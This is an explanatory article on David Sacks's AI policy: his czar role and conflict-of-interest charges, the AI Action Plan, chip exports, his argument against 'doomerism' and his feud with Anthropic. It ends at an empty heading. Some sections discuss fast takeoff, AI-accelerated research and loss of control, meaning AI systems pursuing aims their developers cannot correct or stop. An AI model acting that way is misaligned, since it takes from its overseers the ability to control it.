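# David Sacks on AI: the AI Action Plan, "doomerism", Anthropic and state AI laws

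## Sacks's career, his White House post and the AI Action Plan

David Sacks is a venture capitalist and podcast host who served as White House special advisor for AI and crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. The press usually called him the "AI czar". He still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which only recommends policy. In government he pressed for light regulation at home and wide sales of American AI abroad, and he argued that people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster had misunderstood the technology.

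Some terms recur in the disputes around Sacks. "AI doomerism" is his label for the view that advanced AI is likely to bring catastrophe, though those who hold the view generally reject the label. A "fast takeoff" is a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that its developer leaves every rival behind. Sacks accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of seeking "regulatory capture", in which regulation is bent to serve a regulated company, for instance through rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Many of the proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Sacks favors preemption of state AI laws, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A moratorium, in this debate, is a ban for a set period on making or enforcing state AI laws. The disputes also involve the older law of product liability, which requires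 a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product.

### From PayPal to the Trump campaign

Sacks was born in Cape Town in 1972 and grew up in Tennessee. He earned an economics degree at Stanford and a law degree at the University of Chicago. In 1999 he left the consultancy McKinsey for the startup that became PayPal, where he ran product and later served as chief operating officer. eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002. In 2008 he co-founded Yammer, a social network for companies' internal use, and Microsoft bought it for $1.2 billion in 2012. After ten months as interim chief executive of Zenefits, a human-resources software firm in trouble with insurance regulators, he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in late 2017. By 2023 Craft managed $3.3 billion.

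Most people outside the industry know Sacks from *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with the investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg. He gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney's campaign in 2012, nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's in 2016, and then $50,000 to Ron DeSantis's. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Donald Trump at his San Francisco home that brought in about $12 million, and the next month he spoke at the Republican convention. On December 5, 2024, Trump announced that Sacks would guide the new administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

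### The post and what came after it

Trump created the job for him. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that Sacks would be a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may serve at most 130 days in a 12-month period and may keep private work. With this status, he did not need Senate confirmation or have to sell his holdings. Conflict-of-interest rules still applied, so he would have to step aside from matters that could affect his own investments. According to SFist (2025), which summarized a *New York Times* investigation, Sacks made staying at Craft a condition of taking the job, and the White House agreed.

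Sacks ran no department. He has described his role as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington, and he worked alongside people with more conventional offices. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and co-chairs PCAST with him. Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley figure, advised on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, a June 2026 survey of who held influence, counted Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, was OSTP's senior policy advisor for AI when the White House published its AI strategy in July 2025.

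Sacks gave up the post on March 26, 2026. Trump had picked him to lead PCAST in December 2024 but appointed the council's first members only on March 25, 2026, as the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) shows. Sacks lost formal standing in the move, since the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes PCAST's role as advising the president and making recommendations. By June, Axios reported, influence had spread to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on the work of Sacks and Krishnan. On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar and head of a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to coordinate the government's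 dealings with AI companies and the public, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Sacks has kept speaking publicly, and people still treat him as a voice of the administration. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, called him a top Trump adviser and quoted him as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." A few weeks later, NPR's reporter wrote that Sacks had backed the warnings of AI executives and the idea of a slowdown. That seems to overstate his support. NPR quotes him as saying that tech leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, which sounds more like a dare than agreement.

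### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics objected early on that Sacks was setting policy for industries he still invested in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in 2025 that his crypto investments put him in a position to profit from the policies he made. The *New York Times* published a detailed investigation at the end of November that year. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings labeled 438 of the investments as software or hardware companies, although the firms promote themselves as AI businesses. The paper cited an estimate that the policies he pushed had made as much as $200 billion in new sales possible for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and other large companies. It also reported that some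 of his recommendations went against national security advice and alarmed colleagues in the White House.

Sacks had two White House ethics waivers, which All Global News connects with the sale of most of his crypto and AI assets. Such a waiver normally lets an official work on matters in which he keeps a financial interest, so Sacks would have been freed from some of the duty to recuse himself. The outlet also reports the *Times*'s complaint that his filings do not give the current value of what he kept. His few hundred stakes in AI companies therefore show broad exposure to the industry, but they could make up a large or trivial part of his fortune.

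In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign over the findings and said his status exempted him from key disclosure requirements and anti-corruption laws. The claim about anti-corruption laws goes a bit far, since the recusal rules did apply to him except where a waiver lifted them.

Sacks answered on X the day the story appeared, under the heading "INSIDE NYT'S HOAX FACTORY". He wrote that five reporters had spent five months on accusations that his side had debunked as they came up. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* (Ha, 2025) quotes him calling the result a "nothing burger" made of anecdotes "that don't support the headline". His lawyers said the paper had ignored the ethics guidance he received, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar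 David Sacks* (2025). He also said he had followed the rules for special government employees, as Particle.news' *Sacks, White House Tech Adviser, Denies NYT Conflict Claims* reports. That may well be true and still not settle the matter, because waivers can make it lawful for an official to shape the rules of an industry he has money in without removing his financial interest.

### The AI Action Plan

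The largest policy with his name on it is the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. Trump ordered it on January 23, 2025, with a 180-day deadline, and the White House published it on July 23. It lists more than 90 federal actions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that these were proposals, limited to tools the federal government already had.

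Trump unveiled the plan in Washington at a summit called "Winning the AI Race". According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and politicians, and *All-In*. *All-In* is Sacks's own podcast, and he had signed the plan. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, which AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists as Order 14318 on permits for data centers, Order 14319 on "woke AI" in federal purchasing and Order 14320 on exports of AI technology.

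The plan has three pillars. The longest, on innovation, directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, encourages open models and wider use of AI in government, and funds research into how models work internally and how to control them. It also suggests steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, a forerunner of Sacks's campaign against state laws. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories, and the electricians and technicians needed to build them. The diplomacy and security pillar promotes exports to allies and tighter enforcement of chip controls against adversaries. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

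Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. Ball was the main drafter on staff, according to Wikipedia's article. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a Hyperdimensional post published on release day, Ball named the same three men as authors and gave much of the credit to comments from federal agencies and the public. CSET put the number of public responses at more than 10,000.

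So working out Sacks's share involves some guesswork. The firmest evidence is the separate statements by Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio in the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Only Sacks warned there against "Orwellian uses of AI", and the plan's section on ideological bias fits what he has said at length elsewhere. The plan also opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which is close to his usual argument for exports. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes both Sacks's formula, "let the private sector cook", and Kratsios's, "promotion and protection". The protective parts, on chip controls, model testing and DNA screening, sound more like Kratsios and Rubio, though nobody has published a record of who wrote which passage. Sacks signed the whole plan,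 including the research on controlling AI systems and the testing for weapons risks.

Early reaction to the plan was largely positive, according to CSET, perhaps because the plan adopted so much of what companies and other respondents had asked for. Critics in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) saw this as a big favor to Big Tech. CSET's main complaint was that the plan ignored immigration, although Google and many other respondents had stressed that America's AI talent depends on it.

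The best source for Sacks's reasons is a long interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm posted it on November 3, 2025, as *David Sacks* (2025). StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) includes a transcript.

### Data centers and energy

The AI Action Plan would exempt many data-center projects from full environmental review, open federal land to them and keep existing power plants from closing early. Executive Order 14318 put its permitting proposals into effect.

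Sacks thinks energy is the main limit on the AI boom. New nuclear plants will take five to ten years, he told a16z, so natural gas has to supply the power first. The US has plenty of gas but is short of gas turbines, which only two or three companies make, with a backlog of two or three years. In the meantime, he wants to get more out of the existing grid. Utilities build for the hottest and coldest days of the year, so on average about half of the capacity sits idle, but they cannot promise that spare capacity to a data center that would also need it on the peak days. If large users switched to backup generators for just 40 hours a year, he said, the grid could serve an additional 80 gigawatts. He attributed the figure to energy executives and said regulation, such as limits on running diesel generators, was an obstacle.

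The main objection is that the plan promotes geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion but omits solar and wind, as CSET noted. If turbines are the bottleneck for the next few years, as Sacks says, the plan should favor power sources that do not need them. Fission and fusion, two of the three technologies it singles out for new supply, will not arrive in that time.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The plan favors such models because startups can build on them without depending on a single supplier, businesses and governments can use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and researchers need access to the weights. It proposes to make computing power easier to buy in small amounts, and lets developers decide whether to release their models openly.

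Sacks calls open source "synonymous with freedom". Five large companies were competing at the frontier when he spoke, but he worried that the market might shrink to one or two winners, as it did in internet search. People could then run open models on their own hardware to avoid control by the winning company or by a government putting pressure on it. He also regards open models as the one area where the US trails China. He said this may be because the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek simply believed in openness, or because China is following a strategy, since a country that relies on manufacturing hardware gains when the software that runs on it is free.

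But a developer cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The plan partly acknowledges this problem by calling for the government to test frontier models for weapons risks, but it doesn't make release depend on the results. Whether that is reckless depends mostly on how dangerous the best open models become, and Sacks is much less worried about that than his critics are.

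### "Woke AI"

Sacks's own conviction is plainest in the plan's measures on ideological bias. The plan says the government should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Order 14319 made that purchasing policy. The plan also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET observed that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

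Sacks told a16z that "woke AI" was too mild a name for the danger. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies to its users and rewrites history for whoever holds power. "It's not the Terminator", he said of the biggest risk; "it's 1984." He argues that AI is becoming the main way people get information online and that, as a personal assistant, it will have information on almost every part of its user's life, so a government that could steer it could both censor and watch people. As an example of distorted output, he cites the early version of Google's Gemini that depicted George Washington as Black.

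He also described how a law could lead to this without anyone ordering censorship. He reads Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as making a developer liable when a model's output contributes to a decision that harms a protected group more than others, even if the output is accurate and the developer didn't know how a customer would use it. The only defense he sees is to add a layer that softens or withholds answers in advance.

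Critics reply that the real risk is powerful systems running without oversight, and that Sacks's policies weaken safeguards against discrimination and error, according to the summary of their case in Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. A more uncomfortable objection starts from his own premise. If the fear is that officials will shape what AI tells people, then having officials judge which models are ideologically neutral is an odd remedy. Sacks could answer that the order covers only what the government buys for itself, and that a customer may set terms. But developers prefer to maintain one model for everyone, and a federal contract gives them a strong incentive to make that model meet the government's terms. The worry about political control of AI seems sound to me, but it applies to this administration as much as to the last one.

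### Exports, the diffusion rule and DeepSeek

The plan proposes selling friendly countries the "American AI stack", a package of US chips, cloud services, models and applications. Order 14320 required Lutnick to set up an export program within 90 days, in consultation with Rubio and Kratsios. Sacks contributed the argument for exports and called them perhaps the most controversial thing he had advocated.

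The administration had signaled its general position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyze a promising technology. The US declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. The Action Plan quotes Vance's speech. Sacks shares Vance's view of Europe, saying that AI leadership there means taking the lead in writing the rules.

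Trump broke more sharply with Biden over chips. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", a framework for controlling exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Sacks says it required a government license for every sale of an AI chip anywhere on Earth unless an exception applied. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the framework's rules on access to computing power unprecedented and noted a backlash from allies (CNAS, 2025). Trump rescinded the rule and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

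Sacks bases his case for the repeal on the software business, where the platform with the most users and developers usually wins. He grants that selling to China is a complicated question, because China is a rival and the chips have military uses, but he thinks the decision to sell to everyone else should be easy. He argues that a country that cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that every such customer enlarges the Chinese ecosystem. He cites Huawei's CloudMatrix system of April 2025 as evidence that the company can step in. The system makes up for weaker chips by networking 384 of them together, but it uses a lot of electricity.

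Sacks says that Biden's officials assumed China was too far behind for heavy American regulation to make any difference, and that DeepSeek's release in the first weeks of the Trump administration proved them wrong. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation.

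DeepSeek is strong evidence against complacency about China. It is much weaker evidence on chip exports, because a narrow lead is also a reason to guard the hardware that sustains it. CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can build a competitive system, but it doesn't show that Huawei can supply the Gulf and Southeast Asia in volume. Sacks's evidence for that was that "we are hearing" of Huawei's spread there.

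The main objection concerns security. Sacks's push for looser limits preceded approval of a sale of 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and some White House officials warned that the sale carried security risks, according to Particle.news's summary of the *Times* investigation. Chips sold to a friendly country can end up in an unfriendly one or be used remotely from there. The Action Plan proposes location checks on advanced chips and closer monitoring of buyers, so it evidently treats selling to the rest of the world as a harder question than Sacks does.

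The published strategy for chips in late 2026 is still to sell openly to partners and control exports to adversaries. In June 2026 Lutnick extended export controls to AI models by imposing them on Anthropic, which then withdrew its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the effect as a licensing regime that could come to cover other labs. The models returned on July 1. Sacks had told a16z in November 2025 that requiring developers to get Washington's permission before releasing a model would be a disaster for Silicon Valley.

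## His August 2025 case against AI doomerism, and how it has held up

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), the takeaway was that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post in full and agreed with it, adding that GPT-5 was a good model but no sign that the extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were coming true. Much of what Sacks has since said about AI risk, jobs and government ownership follows from the post.

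### The argument

Sacks said in August 2025 that doomers had predicted a fast takeoff to a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which "shouldn't be possible" in a fast takeoff. He also said that models were developing separate strengths, such as coding or math, that five American companies were competing at the frontier, and that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost.

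The rest of the post is inference. He expected startups to build specialized applications on the general models, so that no single superintelligence would capture all the value. He thought power would stay spread among many companies and their users, which would guard against the "Orwellian" AI he warned about. He hedged more than his headline suggests. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he allowed that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

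Sacks was right that no lab had taken off by August 2025. If one had, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. But a fast takeoff is supposed to begin once AI can do most of the work of AI research, and hardly anyone thought GPT-5 could. People who expected a takeoff in 2027 or 2035 also expected none in 2025.

Sacks also described the views of only some of the people he was arguing with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended something like the one-lab story in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. But *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published four months before Sacks's post, describes a close race. In its catastrophic ending, a Chinese project is only months behind the leading American company, which presses on with a dangerous model partly because its lead is so small.

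### Are the models still close together?

The best open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from each major open-weight model to the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index he used, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A proprietary model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B had trailed by 71 days at its release and DeepSeek-R1 by 130, so the lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

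Compared with closed models, open models now look both more capable and more expensive than Sacks said. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. In another comparison, it put an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of the price.

AI companies have also continued to overtake one another. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025 and overtook them. Sacks's point about specialization is harder to judge, because a general index averages out the differences he had in mind.

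These comparisons cover only released models, so they could miss the start of a takeoff, which would happen in private. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Measuring the lag in days can also hide a growing gap in ability, because if models improve twice as fast, a three-month lag contains as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

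Sacks took the absence of a runaway leader as evidence against self-improvement. That was reasonable in August 2025, but it is now the weakest part of his post.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

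The estimate is imprecise. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks recursive self-improvement on this schedule would probably kill everyone, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

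nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's 2024 jump came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and nobody credited that jump to AI agents doing the research. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If so, each lab had one ordinary speed-up and AI had little to do with either. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, so I would put more weight on its estimate, but outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

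OpenAI's own data raise a similar question. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. gw replied in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research all at once. Such a backlog would make loss suddenly fall faster without any help from AI. General capability indexes also show no matching acceleration, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has so far offered only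 a hypothesis for why.

Even if one company's pace did double, that is still far from a godlike superintelligence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Sacks could fairly say that the disaster has not arrived, but he can no longer say that developments are running opposite to the doomers' predictions.

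### Why competition does not settle the risk

Labs can compete closely even during a fast takeoff, because a takeoff is defined by speed rather than relative position. Rival labs use similar methods and can give their researchers similar AI tools, so they can all accelerate together and keep overtaking each other. In the history nostalgebraist traces, two labs doubled their pace while the lead changed hands. An industry-wide fast takeoff would look, from the outside, a lot like the competition Sacks praised.

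Loss of control is a separate problem, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and they cannot correct or stop it. Having five developers doesn't obviously help, because all five may make the same mistake if they train their models in much the same way. Sacks quotes the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" in place of one dominant AI. That would be reassuring if the humans stayed in charge, but the two sides disagree about whether they would.

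Competition also means that a cautious lab can lose its lead. At the lag Raschka measured, if a leading lab stopped for three months to study its newest model, a model about as good could be available for anyone to download by the end of the pause. This is one reason some people inside the labs want shared limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs commit to common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

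Sacks has a good answer to the fear that a single company or government will control the only powerful AI. Having several strong competitors makes that less likely, and systems from different developers might help catch each other's failures. But he also used the existence of these competitors to dismiss the whole doomer case, much of which never depended on there being only one lab.

### Jobs

In August 2025 Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. He said people had to supply context, prompt the models heavily, check the output and repeat the process before a business got much value. So he called predictions of mass job loss as overhyped as AGI, and repeated the saying that you will lose your job to someone who uses AI better than you, rather than to AI.

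People still have to check the work, but the models can go much longer between instructions. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Someone has to identify the failures, but one person might now check work that three people used to do. The saying would offer little comfort to the other two, because it is about who keeps the job and could stay true even if the number of jobs fell a lot.

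In June 2026 Sacks pointed to the May jobs report, which showed that employers had added about 172,000 jobs, twice what economists expected. He said "a lot of that is because of AI", as Moriarty reported. The number does count against an imminent jobs apocalypse, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, since a national total cannot separate AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted Sacks's post with a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which showed layoffs jumping 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". Such counts have their own problems, because they rely on the reasons employers give, and blaming AI for layoffs makes a company look better than blaming weak sales.

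Studies that compare similar workers are more useful. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in the same month as Sacks's post. They used US payroll records from ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

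Both results could be true, because employers may stop hiring beginners well before they cut anyone's pay or hours. Both fit Sacks's claim that there was no general collapse, but the Stanford study suggests that some people were already losing out when he made it. Both predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what comes next.

Sacks has had some support from two unlikely sources. By June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, had both withdrawn their predictions of a jobs apocalypse, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the retractions may be no better evidence than the original predictions.

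### Effective altruism and its funders

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The board said it fired him because he had not been consistently candid with it, but many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement and came to see its followers as people who would wreck a company over speculative fears.

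Sacks attributes the spread of doomerism mainly to effective altruism. In 2025 he told Republicans that Barack Obama's sharing of warnings about AI and jobs was part of an "influence operation" organized by effective altruist billionaires. That November he wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his numbers to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt finds that a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI.

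The money is real and comes from a small circle of donors. Sacks calls it "propaganda money", but the total covers a good deal besides persuasion. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for technical research on making AI systems safe. Another donor on the list, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune when his crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. To show that donors had bought public opinion, Sacks would need to know how much of the billion went on publicity and whether it changed anyone's mind.

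Sacks cites a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. The gap is a poor test of his theory. Sacks himself said at Davos in January 2026 that optimism is lower across Western countries generally, which points to causes broader than a few American donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires mostly talk about something else. He called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

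Even a perfectly coordinated campaign could be about a real danger. Adelstein also argues that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously doesn't show that the risk is unreal. A funder's motives are a good reason to check the claims more carefully, but the claims still have to be judged on the evidence. Sacks should want the same standard, given how many AI investments he had when he was making the opposite case.

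### Bailouts and government stakes

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the financing of the company's chips, then retracted the idea. Sacks responded on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

This is the August argument applied in practice. It works well when a single company has managed its money badly, but less well in a bubble, because the frontier companies all depend on investors' appetite for the same technology and a crash could hit several of them together. Even one failure would move the market toward the concentration Sacks fears, since the survivors would pick up its customers and staff. His August post had raised that possibility. A bailout might still be a bad idea, because it would reward reckless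 borrowing and bind the company to the government, but the number of competitors isn't enough on its own to rule one out.

Seven months later he used the same reasoning against public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own 50% of the AI companies so that it could share the profits and block decisions that might harm Americans. Sacks wrote that he could "almost support" the plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about job losses. But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress and could end in the "Orwellian" AI he fears. He relies on competition among private companies to prevent that, and a common owner would weaken that competition.

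Trump, his former boss, was less worried. Ma reported that on the same day Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" that would give the public a share of the companies' success. Officials had talked with AI executives about firms handing over shares voluntarily, perhaps to pay dividends to households. Sacks's warning applies most strongly to the Sanders plan, which would give the government a say in how the companies behave. Nonvoting shares would carry much less of that danger, although a government that profits from a few large companies has a reason to protect them from new rivals.

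### Pessimism, climate change and Mythos

During 2026, Sacks talked less about what the doomers had got wrong and more about the harm their pessimism could do. At Davos, he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). One of his examples was Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers.

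Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replies that concern about AI is bipartisan. Bove's reporting supports this. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor whose presidential campaign Sacks had supported, also wanted more limits on data centers, and members of both parties at a House hearing that month broadly agreed that AI could harm children. These worries are mostly about power bills, land and schools, so they do little to support predictions of extinction, but they make it hard to argue that a few left-leaning donors invented the public's unease.

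In June Sacks went further, telling Fox Business that "AI has become the new climate change". He meant an imminent catastrophe that people invoke to demand government intervention, with "very little evidence to support it". He said he was open to evidence of a real problem. In the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and accepted that some frontier models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. By August he was mocking Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

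The remark about Mythos is in tension with the rest of his case. One can worry about hackers without expecting anybody to lose control of AI, but in August 2025 Sacks counted the spread of capable open models as good news. Open-weight models now trail the best public ones by three or four months on general measures. They may be further behind at hacking, which a general index doesn't isolate. If the lag in hacking is similar, a capability that Sacks compares to a weapon will be free to download within months of its first release.

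## His charge that Anthropic uses fear to win regulation

Sacks blames effective altruist donors for much of the public's fear of AI. He also thinks Anthropic promotes that fear as part of a business plan to achieve regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because it keeps newcomers out. Whether Anthropic is doing this depends largely on which of its proposals one considers.

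### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, set off the dispute with an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes him as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On October 14, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

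Reid Hoffman, a former PayPal colleague of Sacks whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, then called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Hoffman answered that Sacks evidently hadn't read his post. Nolan (2025) reports the whole exchange in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Both men said little about whether the rules hurt startups.

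Amodei published a statement on October 21 about "inaccurate claims" regarding Anthropic's policies. He didn't name Sacks, and he said he agreed with Vance that AI policy should maximize helpful uses and minimize harmful ones. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. He noted that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe.

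Sacks put the argument more carefully on *All-In* in March 2026, the day after he gave up his White House post. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". He granted that its reasons might be ideological, but said the rules would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

Sacks charges that Anthropic's warnings lead to rules, that those rules hurt small and open-weight developers most, that Anthropic gains from this, and that it issues the warnings in order to gain. He could be right about the effects of the rules even if he is wrong about why Anthropic wants them.

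### Do the warnings produce the rules?

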